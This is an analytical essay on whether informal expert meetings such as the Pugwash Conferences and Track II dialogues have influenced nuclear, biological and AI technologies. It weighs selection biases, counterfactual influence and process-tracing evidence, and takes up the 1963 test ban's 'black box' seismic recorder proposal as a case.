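# Do informal expert meetings change the course of dangerous technologies?

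## Informal expert meetings and how they could affect a technology

An informal expert meeting is a usually closed gathering of experts who speak for themselves and cannot bind a government or a company. Since 1957, scientists and former officials have used such meetings to try to limit nuclear weapons, biological weapons, genetic engineering and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The best-known series is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss safety rules for their own experiments with DNA spliced from different organisms. It is unclear whether these meetings changed what anyone built, banned or delayed, or only accompanied changes that would have come anyway.

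The answer bears on money and effort that people are spending now. Slaughter and Chehade (2023) called for a new Pugwash movement to work out a framework for governing AI. A year later Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, presented the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, as a similar exchange for a new technology. Gardels credited Pugwash with influence on treaties covering nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, missile defence, and chemical and biological arms. (Gardels also co-founded the institute that hosted the dialogues' third meeting, so this is not a disinterested verdict.)

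Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is a major funder of AI safety work, has drawn on the same history. In *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, Karnofsky (2019) wrote for the foundation that Pugwash looked like a case of strong philanthropic impact, but based this on a literature review, not a detailed case study. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, still lists that review among the historical studies that inform its approach.

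Pugwash has also taken up AI. According to its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, Pugwash was an organising partner of a three-day assembly near Rome in July 2026, where its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, compared the present with the dawn of the nuclear age. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) there. The declaration invokes the words of Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, whose 1955 appeal led to the first Pugwash meeting.

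The organisers of AI meetings are copying the format of the Pugwash conferences, so it matters whether those conferences changed the course of the nuclear arms race. If they did, meetings are among the cheapest ways to limit a dangerous technology, but if they didn't, the organisers are copying a format that never worked.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I is official diplomacy between governments. A current example is the agreement reported in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (Kahn, September 2026). Track II refers to policy talks between people from rival countries or parties, none of whom attend as officials. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* recounts how the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of such talks, which governments later took over.

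Track 1.5 talks are unofficial talks in which some serving officials take part, by convention in a personal capacity. NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, gives the example of a dialogue between China and the United States on nuclear strategy, which ran from 2004 to 2019. Think-tank experts and retired officials met with serving officials and military officers.

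Officials who attend informal meetings can report what they hear directly to their ministries, and a Track 1.5 channel, which includes officials, can keep working when official talks break down. But people may speak more freely when no officials are present, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) suggests that a group without officials is sometimes more likely to get past an impasse.

The term "informal expert meeting" is broader than any of these labels. For example, a conference of biologists about their own laboratory practice is not Track II, because it has no rival parties, but it may still change a technology.

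### The Pugwash Conferences

The Pugwash conferences began as a response to the hydrogen bomb. On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Einstein and other eminent scientists had signed. Its signatories asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to "assemble in conference" about the danger (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*).

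Bringing the scientists together took two years, and funding was a large part of the difficulty. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, describes how the industrialist Cyrus Eaton wrote to Russell within days of the manifesto, offering to pay for the conference if it met at his lodge in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Russell's circle declined, and also turned down an offer from the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis that was tied to meeting in Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain, and they went back to Eaton. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met at the lodge.

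Eaton paid for the first two conferences in full. For the third, in Austria in 1958, about a dozen donors gave $24,000 towards the Americans' travel, of which Eaton gave $10,000. His office staff typed up papers and proceedings overnight. The organisers did without them at a 1959 meeting near Vienna. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who did most of the organising, judged that meeting less effective, probably because it wasn't properly organised.

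Eaton also gave speeches at the conferences and advertised a friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and the American participants feared for their reputations at home. In October 1960 three of them announced in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Eaton would fund no more conferences and could attend only as a guest.

The working rules remained in use after the patron's involvement ended. A small steering group, the Continuing Committee, decided whom to invite, often on a word-of-mouth recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. Participants came as individuals, in Rotblat's phrase "representing nobody but ourselves". They circulated papers in advance, talked in private for three to five days, and agreed not to tell outsiders who had said what. The committee also set aside small rooms for impromptu conversations and organized evening banquets,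 concerts and picnics, which gave people more chances to talk off the record.

Pugwash participants claimed to represent nobody, which was useful but only partly true. Kraft and Sachse point out that communist governments chose their participants for political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Western participants were more often outsiders whom their own governments distrusted. In the early 1960s, the American and British governments began to see value in the conferences and sent scientific advisers and defence intellectuals. In today's terms, Pugwash started as Track II and moved some way towards Track 1.5.

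The American Pugwash group ran on little money. It wanted $50,000 for 1963, roughly $410,000 in 2019 dollars, and in most years got by on about half of what it wanted, according to the review that Karnofsky quotes. Its income in 1964 was $21,000. Even so, by 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one Pugwash conference.

Pugwash and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to make nuclear weapons matter less in relations between states and, eventually, to get rid of them. Because the prize recognised their efforts, it is weak evidence that they achieved results. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, take the award, and praise from Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, as a sign that Pugwash mattered politically. They also say that its influence is difficult to assess because it worked through informal channels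 and many of the relevant records remain classified.

### The chain from a meeting to an outcome

For an informal expert meeting to change a technology's course, most of the necessary steps have to happen after the meeting. The meeting first changes an idea or a belief. Someone then takes the idea to people who can act on it, a step that researchers of Track II diplomacy call transfer. Those people make a different decision than they otherwise would have, and that decision changes the technology's course. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* lists what the organisation can contribute today, including convening experts who do not normally interact and building shared understanding, which both come at the start of this chain.

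Transfer has attracted the most study and takes several forms. Participants brief officials in confidence or send them memos. They can also bypass officials by writing for newspapers or giving speeches. *The future of track two diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015) notes that participants sometimes take government posts themselves, bringing their ideas with them. Kissinger attended Pugwash conferences as a Harvard academic and later worked in the White House.

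Informal expert meetings do not reliably affect a technology. Jones (2026) writes in *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements* that such dialogues rarely lead directly to an official agreement. More often, they open contact between parties who had none, or let the parties consider ideas that official negotiators cannot.

The chance that a meeting stops a weapon falls with each step that has to succeed, as an invented example shows. Suppose missile engineers from two rival countries spend three days discussing a new weapon. Four steps must follow, each with a 50% chance of happening if the one before it does: some of the engineers leave persuaded that satellites could check compliance with a ban, one of them gets the idea to a minister, this leads the two governments to sign a ban, and both actually stop building the weapon. The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.5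 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

Running a better meeting has a limited effect. If superb preparation raises the first figure to 90%, the overall chance of success reaches only about 11%. Raising all four figures to 80% would bring it to 41%, but organisers have little influence over ministers and less over weapons factories. Holding eleven such meetings would give a roughly even chance that at least one succeeds at every step, provided that their outcomes were independent. They would hardly be independent, though, since the same engineers would probably return and report to the same unpersuaded minister.

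Organisers have tried different ways to influence a technology through meetings, and each has its own weak point. A meeting that supplies a technical idea depends on officials wanting one. A meeting that aims to persuade people with access to leaders depends on that access lasting and on the leaders being open to advice. Joint experiments can show that a method of checking an agreement works, but only if governments let the equipment and the scientists in. Researchers who write rules for their own field have the most direct influence because they do the work themselves, but they have difficulty influencing people who did not attend.

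### Changed people, changed policy, changed technology

Accounts of these meetings often fail to distinguish between three kinds of result. A meeting may change its participants, who come to trust a counterpart or understand a problem differently. It may change government or company policy. It may also change the technology itself, so that someone builds less of it, builds it later or builds it differently.

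In *Talking to the Enemy*, a study of unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, Kaye asks whether the talks taught participants to think about security more cooperatively and, separately, whether the ideas gained recognition in society or influenced official policy. The RAND edition devotes a part to each of three roles: the "socialization" of the people who attend, "filtering", in which they make others' ideas their own, and "transmission" into new policies. *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009) also evaluates transfer separately, by comparing four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. For a dangerous technology, it also matters whether a new policy changes what governments build, because a government can sign a treaty and go on building. The 1963 test ban, for instance, left underground nuclear tests legal.

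Changes in the participants are the easiest result to document, since one can ask them, and organisers are tempted to document nothing else. Kraft and Sachse acknowledge that it is hard to say whether a friendship made at a conference counts as influence, or whether an off-the-record remark does if it later comes up among senior policymakers. They propose looking beyond influence in the narrow sense and suggest that Pugwash's long life is an indicator of its usefulness. That approach is reasonable for historians of science and politics, but it does not help much with the question here, because the benefits to attendees can be enough to keep a series of meetings going for decades.

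### Counterfactual influence

Even a real change in the technology does not show that the meeting made the difference. The quantity that matters is counterfactual influence:

**counterfactual influence = P(outcome with the meeting) − P(outcome without the meeting)**

In the invented missile example, suppose there was a 30% chance that both countries would have dropped the missile anyway, perhaps because it cost too much, and that this chance had nothing to do with the meeting. With the meeting, the probability that they drop it is 1 − (0.70 × 0.9375), or about 34.4%, so the meeting's influence is 4.4 percentage points. That is less than the 6% chance that the chain holds, because the chain sometimes holds when the countries would have dropped the missile anyway. If the chance of their dropping it anyway had been 90%, the meeting's influence would shrink to 0.6 of a point, even though the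 chain would be just as likely to hold.

The outcome also needs to be defined by a date. A meeting that brings a ban forward by five years may greatly affect whether the ban comes by a given year, even though it has no influence on whether the ban ever comes. For a weapon that countries are producing in quantity, those five years can be most of what is at stake.

Even a small increase in the chance of a treaty may be worth the money. Suppose a year of meetings costs $410,000, the budget the American Pugwash group hoped to have for 1963, in 2019 dollars, and raises the probability of an effective treaty by one percentage point. The cost is then $41 million per expected additional treaty, which seems cheap if the treaty holds back a weapon. So a sceptic has to argue that the meetings have almost no effect on that probability or lower it, not merely that they usually fail.

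An informal expert meeting can leave the world worse off than if it had not been held. Ruhl, who advises donors on Track II dialogues, recommends that organisers keep the relevant governments informed to avoid interfering with official Track I talks, demand evidence for claims about what a technology can do, and exclude topics whose discussion might hand over a dangerous capability. Each precaution addresses a way a meeting could do harm. For any real meeting, however, no one can observe what would have happened without it, and the meetings that people remember are not a random sample of those that took place.

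## Telling influence from coincidence

Scientists from rival countries have often met in the years before their governments signed an arms agreement. That sequence is weak evidence that the meetings helped, because four selection effects can make meetings look influential even when they changed nothing. Organisers find it easiest to hold a meeting when relations are already improving, and they tend to invite people who already sympathise with its aims. Afterwards, people remember the meetings that came before a success, and the organisers write much of the history.

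### Meetings held during a thaw

Governments have a lot of control over whether rival experts can meet. In the early 1960s, the US State Department barred advisers to the US arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. A government that wants better relations lets more of its experts travel and is also more willing to sign agreements. Meetings and agreements can therefore both become more common without either causing the other.

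Meetings can seem to have a large effect on agreements even when they have none, as an invented example shows. Suppose two rivals spend 50 years of a century in thaw and 50 in hostility. They reach an agreement in 40% of the thaw years and 5% of the hostile years, whether or not their scientists meet. Organisers hold a meeting in 40 of the thaw years but only 10 of the hostile ones.

| | Years with a meeting | Expected agreements | Years without a meeting | Expected agreements |
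|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaw | 40 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Hostility | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 2 |
| All years | 50 | 16.5 (33%) | 50 | 6 (12%) |

The meetings have no effect, but a historian who compared the overall figures would conclude that they nearly triple the rate of agreement, from 12% to 33%.

Comparing thaw years only with other thaw years, and hostile years only with other hostile years, removes the gap. But historians have to judge from incomplete records whether a year was a thaw. If they mislabel one year in five at random, then among the years they label as thaws, agreements come in 38% of those with a meeting and 23% of those without. Among the years they label as hostile, the figures are 23% and 7%. About 15 points of the original 21-point gap therefore remain after this correction.

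Several such influences operated at once during the Cold War. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists rough parity between the American and Soviet arsenals, the cost of the arms race and, mainly on the Soviet side, the memory of the Second World War and fear of nuclear war. Khrushchev complained in 1960 that "missiles are not cucumbers", since nobody can eat them and a country needs only so many. Popular protest in the United States also favoured restraint. Agreement became harder when governments tied arms control to disputes such as the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Any of these influences could have affected both the scientists' chances of meeting and the governments' willingness to sign.

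Goodwill can also result from cooperation. Advocates of dialogue often cite the reconciliation of France and Germany after the Second World War. But Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, points out that France began to cooperate because it judged this was in its national interest, and that the two peoples came to see each other in a more human light only after decades of regular cooperation.

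The bias can also make useful meetings look harmful. Suppose organisers concentrate on emergencies, so that they hold meetings in 40 hostile years and 10 thaw years, and each meeting raises the chance of an agreement by ten percentage points. Agreements would then come in 22% of the years with meetings and 33% of the years without. In *The influence of directive strategies on settlement duration*, Gartner found a similar pattern among mediators who use the most forceful methods. A standard analysis showed that these methods had no effect on how long a settlement lasted. Gartner argues that this result is misleading because a negative selection effect masked the mediation's positive effect. So a sceptic can't correct for the bias simply by marking down every favourable result.

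Influence can also run from the government to the meeting. Officials sometimes ask participants in Track II dialogues to float an idea and report how the other side reacts. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* describes this as a way to spare official negotiators embarrassment. (Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that advises donors and has funded several such dialogues.) If the idea later appears in a treaty, the record will show scientists discussing it first. The meeting may still have helped by testing the idea, but the idea came from officials.

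### Sympathetic participants

An organiser who wants a productive discussion has little reason to invite people who think the exercise is foolish, so participants who favour arms control after a meeting may well have favoured it before. If they later enter government and negotiate an agreement, they might have done so even if they had never attended.

The interim agreement on Iran's nuclear programme of November 2013 shows how hard it is to rule out coincidence. Influential Americans and Iranians had been meeting in Track II dialogues for more than ten years. Participants included Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister at the time of the agreement, and Puneet Talwar, a White House official who became instrumental in both the official talks and a secret back channel. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), the report of a graduate policy workshop at Princeton, compares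 proposals published by dialogue participants with the terms of the agreement. In April 2013, for instance, a group called the Iran Project proposed that Iran enrich uranium to no more than 3.5% to 5%, and in November Iran agreed to a limit of 5%.

This is better evidence than a sequence of dates because it traces particular people and terms. Still, the Iranians who spent years talking to former American officials were probably among those who most wanted a deal. When Hassan Rouhani became president in 2013 and wanted to negotiate, he had reason to appoint such people whether or not they had attended any dialogues. The 5% limit is also close to the enrichment of ordinary power-reactor fuel, so negotiators who had never heard of the Iran Project could easily have chosen it.

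Allen and colleagues noted that most of the Iran dialogues included only retired diplomats or military leaders, and they urged organisers to bring in sceptics, such as congressional staff. They wanted to stop opponents from wrecking a deal, but including sceptics would also make it easier to tell whether a meeting had any influence. If a meeting wins over a sceptic, it has changed someone's mind, which is much harder to show when the participants already agree.

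### Remembered successes

Kaye counted hundreds of unofficial dialogues across the Middle East and South Asia. Many analysts and practitioners associate the whole practice with one of them, the Israeli-Palestinian talks at Oslo, but many of the others differed from Oslo in that they were not secret, not bilateral, or not aimed at a settlement.

With so many dialogues, some will precede a breakthrough by chance. Suppose there were 300, none had any effect, and each had a 2% chance of being followed by a breakthrough for unrelated reasons. About six would look like successes, while the other 294 would leave little behind except some conference papers. Someone reading a book of case studies about the six could not tell that the dialogues had achieved nothing.

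Kaye found that most of the literature on Track II dialogues was largely positive and overstated their impact. Mainstream scholars of international relations mostly ignored the dialogues, and many policy practitioners saw few concrete results. These groups may have been drawing on different samples, since people who study conflict resolution read about the memorable cases while officials sit through briefings on the rest.

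### Histories written by the organisers

For decades, the best-informed historians of Pugwash were the people who ran it. Clavarino notes in the 2019 review forum that Rotblat, one of its founders, wrote many of the works about it. In Italy, most of the publications came from Francesco Calogero, its secretary general from 1989 to 1997. Rubinson points out in *Pugwash literature review* (2019) that Pugwash has no institutional archive, so outsiders have little to check the insiders' accounts against. But insiders do not always claim great influence for Pugwash. In their 2025 book on it, Christiansen and Simonen call its impact on world politics "modest" and remark on how large its reputation is nonetheless.

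A Soviet document shows what an insider's account can and can't establish. On 24 September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report on the movement's first fifteen years for the Presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He wrote that governments had taken up several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties. According to Evangelista, he listed six agreements that had resulted from these proposals:

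- the Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)
- the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor (1971)
- the Biological Weapons Convention (1972)
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)
- SALT I, which capped American and Soviet long-range missile launchers (1972).

Evangelista, who consulted the Academy's archives in Moscow, considers the report particularly valuable but notes that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support. That gave him a reason to make exaggerated claims. It was also a good time to make them, since governments had signed three of the six agreements only that spring.

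Millionshchikov's account deserves some weight because he was writing for senior Soviet scientists, some of whom could have spotted a wild claim, and because he did not include every agreement. Evangelista lists nine arms control agreements from 1959 to 1972, and Millionshchikov left out four of them: the treaties on Antarctica, outer space and a nuclear-free Latin America, and the agreement to set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington. But Millionshchikov's list names only outcomes, so it doesn't show who carried which proposal to whom, or what the Soviet government would have done otherwise.

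Evangelista follows the list with a second quotation, which is more informative about how Pugwash might have worked. In it, the meetings are important for the dialogue between people who know the problems well and "can unofficially inform those government bodies" that deal with them. A Soviet participant would know whether this information was passed on, but would be less likely to know whether the officials did anything different because of it.

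### Process tracing

One way to tell whether a meeting led to a treaty or merely came before it is to look for the evidence that each step between them should have left. Political scientists call this process tracing. If the meeting did lead to the treaty, there might be a letter in which a participant admits changing their mind, a memo to a minister that repeats the new argument, and minutes in which the minister uses it. The investigator also has to look for evidence that a rival explanation would leave, such as an earlier memo in which finance ministry officials complain about the cost of the weapon.

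How much a piece of evidence matters depends on how much more likely it is if the meeting mattered than if it didn't. Bayes' theorem gives the exact rule:

**P(mattered | evidence) = P(mattered) × P(evidence | mattered) ÷ P(evidence)**

Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% probability that a meeting was decisive in bringing about a treaty. A participant then praises the meeting in a memoir. Such praise is 90% likely if the meeting was decisive, but participants enjoy meetings and like to think well of their own efforts, so it is 60% likely even if it wasn't. The memoir therefore raises the probability only slightly, from 10% to (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60), or about 14%.

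Suppose that, instead of the memoir, the investigator finds an archived record of a leader using the meeting's argument to justify the treaty. Leaders don't always give their reasons and clerks don't always write them down, so such a record is only 30% likely even if the meeting mattered. It is 3% likely if the meeting didn't matter. The probability that the meeting mattered then rises from 10% to (0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.03), or about 53%. The record is less likely than the praise in either case, but it is stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely if the meeting mattered as if it didn't. For the praise, that ratio is only one and a half.

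Failing to find the record would lower the probability only slightly, from 10% to about 7%, because in most cases such a record was never made or has not survived. If the archive is closed, failing to find it should barely change the estimate. This is a serious problem for the Soviet Union, where participants may have had the best access to leaders but the files have been among the hardest for historians to see.

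More testimony is usually a poor substitute for a missing document, because witnesses' accounts are rarely independent of each other. Five witnesses as good as the first would raise the probability to 46% if their accounts were independent. But veterans of the same conferences have the same reasons to value those meetings and have probably read each other's memoirs, so the fifth account may add almost nothing to the first.

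The 3% figure also needs defending, because the result depends heavily on it. If the meeting's argument had already appeared in newspapers and scientific journals, the leader could have picked it up there. If that raises the chance of finding such a record without any influence from the meeting to 15%, the record raises the probability of influence from 10% to only 18%. The best evidence is therefore something distinctive, such as an unusual number, a peculiar phrase or a technical design that nobody had published. Iran's 5% enrichment limit isn't distinctive in this way.

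Even when every step from a meeting to a policy can be traced, it may still be unclear whether the policy would have happened without the meeting. Founders Pledge retells the historian Niall Ferguson's account of how Pugwash contributed to the American opening to China. Kissinger noticed in 1966 that Soviet attitudes towards China had soured. He was invited to Prague through Pugwash, and in 1967 he met Antonín Šnejdárek there, who had ties to both Pugwash and Czech intelligence. Šnejdárek told him that the Soviets feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Two years later, Kissinger became national security adviser, and he later helped bring about that rapprochement.

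All the steps needed for influence are there, and the information was valuable and not widely known. But in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, which made the Sino-Soviet split obvious to everyone. Founders Pledge concludes that it can't confidently credit Pugwash, because Kissinger might have reached the same policy from his study of the European balance of power, and any other adviser might have seen the opportunity. If Pugwash mattered here, it may have been by giving Kissinger the idea a couple of years early.

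### Studies that compare many meetings

Researchers use process tracing to study one case at a time. They have also compared groups of meetings, which helps show how often meetings work, but each comparison covers only part of the causal chain from a meeting to a change in a technology.

The largest comparison concerns final outcomes. In *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, Böhmelt (2010) studied outsiders' attempts to mediate conflicts. By Allen and colleagues' count, the data contain 345 instances of unofficial, or Track II, diplomacy in 70 conflicts. Official mediation tended to be the most effective, because governments bring more leverage and resources. Combining official and unofficial efforts could work better than either alone. Founders Pledge puts that advantage at a factor of 1.2 over official mediation alone.

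Conflicts that attract mediators are not a random set, so Böhmelt corrected for this with a statistical method called the Heckman selection model. It first estimates how likely each conflict was to receive mediation, then estimates the success of mediation while allowing for unmeasured factors that affect both. The method works best when some known factor makes mediation more likely but does not directly affect whether it succeeds, and such factors are scarce in international politics. Correcting for whether a conflict attracted any mediators also does not explain why some conflicts attracted both kinds.

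Founders Pledge funds dialogues and so has a reason to rely on this result, but it calls the evidence weak. Parties to milder disputes may accept mediation more readily, unofficial organisers may choose conflicts where they expect to succeed, and parties that badly want a settlement may invite more mediators. These effects could matter even if they were weak. A factor of 1.2 would turn a 40% success rate into 48%, whereas in the invented century above, thaws alone produced a ratio of 2.75. Böhmelt's mediators were also trying to settle conflicts, so his findings bear on whether unofficial talks help to produce agreements, but not on whether an agreement then changes what anyone builds.

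In a RAND study, Kaye compared fewer cases in more depth, examining effects on everything from participants' thinking to official policy. The Middle East and South Asia suit a comparison because both have bitter territorial disputes, nuclear-armed states, and similar security dialogues that outsiders started in the early 1990s. Kaye found the South Asian dialogues somewhat more effective and observed that the lack of progress in official Arab-Israeli talks had held back the unofficial ones in the Middle East.

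That finding supports the idea that political climate determines much of what a dialogue can achieve, which is the timing problem again. But the comparison covers only two regions, and many other differences between them could explain the result. Kaye noted in 2005 that the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 raised public awareness of security issues in South Asia and led people to form civil society groups around them. Those groups could have spread similar ideas on their own, making the dialogues look more effective.

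The 2013 Princeton workshop interviewed 80 organisers and participants in Norway, Sweden, Britain, Israel and the Palestinian territories, Turkey and Qatar, and sat in on several dialogues. Interviews like these can reveal how participants brief officials and what they think they learned, but not what would have happened without the dialogues. Organisers are also unlikely to describe their own work as useless, though the workshop did hear some less flattering accounts, including that participants sometimes come away less confident that an agreement is possible.

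Allen and colleagues were impatient with practitioners who say that Track II can't be measured, and found few attempts by independent outsiders to measure it. They drafted a questionnaire for participants to fill in before, during and after a dialogue, and proposed that funders set aside a fixed part of each budget for outside evaluators. The questionnaire would show whether participants' views changed, but not whether the dialogue was the cause unless there was also a comparison group, since the news changes people's views too.

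Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, did use comparison groups when they studied a four-day workshop that brought together members of different ethnic groups during Sri Lanka's long conflict. Participants later showed more empathy towards the other ethnicity than people in two control groups. This is fairly good evidence about the first link in the chain, provided that the control groups resembled the participants in everything except attendance. If the participants were already more open-minded, some of the difference would have existed without the workshop.

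A later study in Sri Lanka, reported by USIP, was less encouraging. This randomised field experiment at the University of Colombo tested whether a reconciliation programme changed attitudes linked to the risk of atrocities. The effect may have been limited, which USIP attributes to the programme's short duration and a risk of selection bias. Randomisation prevents selection bias only if the people assigned to each group take part and answer the questions, and a programme for students can easily lose the least interested ones.

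The wider research on contact between groups finds a modest average effect. Founders Pledge cites a 2006 meta-analysis in which more contact was correlated with less prejudice, with a mean correlation of −0.215, which corresponds to less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge chose not to base its case for dialogues on this research, partly because something other than prejudice may divide two states. For example, a missile designer may like a foreign colleague and still think his own country needs the missile.

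The cleanest evidence that meetings have any effect comes from academic life, where chance sometimes decides who meets. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans at the last moment. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used this as a natural experiment, with a comparable conference that went ahead as a control, and estimated that the cancellation reduced a participant's likelihood of writing a paper with another participant by 16%. The storm hit regardless of which political scientists already wanted to work together, so the estimate largely avoids the usual worry that the people at a meeting were already inclined towards its outcome.

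In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned biomedical researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where participants shared information about their work. Two researchers who attended the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, but the likelihood rose only from 0.16% to 0.28%. The sessions therefore produced about one extra joint application for every 800 pairs of researchers who met.

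The two studies are good evidence that expert meetings have some effect. People who meet are more likely to work together, and in the Harvard case an hour and a half was enough to make a difference. But political scientists can write a paper together without anyone's permission, while a physicist who wants a test ban has to persuade a government. None of the experiments tests whether an idea passes from a participant to a minister and changes the decision. The main evidence on that question still comes from individual cases.

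### The argument from rare large successes

If most dialogues achieve nothing and a few achieve a great deal, the typical dialogue may be the wrong thing to study. Suppose a funder spends $40 million on 200 dialogues at $200,000 each, the middle of the range that Founders Pledge reports for a single session. If 199 fail and one brings about a treaty worth $1 billion, the return is $25 for every dollar spent. A close study of the one success would show whether the gain was real and how it came about, while an average over all 200 would mostly describe failures.

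Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* similarly weights each possible outcome of a grant by its probability, and judges Track II diplomacy a highly promising and neglected way to reduce the risk of war. Spending on Track II is small by the standards of defence policy. Allen and colleagues estimated that ten major American funders together spent between $1.2 million and $3.9 million a year on it from 2002 to 2011.

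I think the argument justifies studying the best cases closely, and an obvious candidate is Evangelista's claim that Pugwash scientists helped bring about the 1972 limits on missile defence. But it doesn't justify taking them at face value. If 2% of dialogues precede a breakthrough by chance, 200 dialogues will produce about four impressive stories even if no dialogue influenced anything. The most impressive story would then be the luckiest one, so a famous case should have to meet a higher standard of evidence than an obscure one.

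A case study also can't show how often dialogues succeed. In the example, the funder breaks even if one dialogue in 5,000 brings about the treaty, so the dialogues could be worth funding even if far fewer than one in 200 succeeded. But this holds only if at least one of the successes is genuine and the failures do no harm.

The assumption about harm is the more doubtful of the two. The same Founders Pledge report warns that projects in this field often have the potential to do great harm as well as great good. A participant might exaggerate a military capability and frighten the other side into matching it, or an unofficial proposal might leak and disrupt official negotiations. If one of 200 dialogues brings about a treaty and another prevents an equally valuable one, the funder has spent $40 million for no net benefit. Organisers have little reason to write about a dialogue that did harm,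 and may never learn that it did.

Successful cases alone also can't show funders what to copy. Suppose every celebrated dialogue included people with access to national leaders. Funders would have good reason to seek out such people if few of the failed dialogues had included them, but no reason if the failed dialogues had included them just as often.

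## Supplying a technical idea: the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up all nuclear tests except underground ones, is one of the agreements most often credited to Pugwash. It is a test case for the simplest way a meeting can lead to an outcome, in which scientists supply a technical idea and governments adopt it. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, six American and Soviet scientists proposed a sealed, unmanned earthquake recorder, soon nicknamed the "black box". Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy about it that same month, but the treaty signed the following August did not use black boxes.

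### Explosions, earthquakes and inspectors

A nuclear explosion in the open air releases radioactive debris that other countries can collect. If a country seals an explosion underground, outsiders can usually detect only the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva at their governments' request to work out how to tell explosions from earthquakes. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they concluded that a control system with enough seismic stations could identify at least 90% of events of five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT.

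They expected much less success with smaller explosions. A country could also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, told a Senate subcommittee in 1962 that muffled explosions well above ten kilotons could escape the system the West was then proposing.

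Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors on Soviet soil. Moscow called this a cover for espionage. When it withdrew its offer of inspections in November 1961, it complained of "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Some Americans privately saw its point. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, conceded in a recorded White House meeting that the Soviets "probably have some basis for their suspicions". Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues transcribe the recording in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*.

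The two sides haggled for years over how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year:

| Date | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Early October 1962 | at least 12 | none |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The last row comes from the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, and the others from Jacobson and Stein.

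The number of inspections mattered because inspectors would spend most of their visits on earthquakes. Suppose the seismic network records 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. With three inspections they have a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site, and with eight they have a 60% chance. (Real inspectors would do better, because they would have intelligence reports to guide them.) If better instruments show that 30 of the tremors were ordinary earthquakes, leaving 20 unexplained, three inspections also give a 60% chance. So good enough instruments might have made the Soviet figure of three acceptable to Washington.

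### The proposal in London

The conference met from 3 to 7 September 1962. Three Americans, D. R. Inglis, R. S. Leghorn and A. Rich, signed a statement with three Soviet scientists, L. A. Artsimovich, Y. V. Riznichenko and I. Y. Tamm. They proposed that each host government install sealed recorders and periodically return them to an international commission, which would analyse the records. A recorder close to a tremor can usually show whether it was an earthquake, and stations outside the country would provide a check against tampering. The six wrote that with such data the commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections". The Soviet signatories thereby accepted some inspections at a time when their government was offering none.

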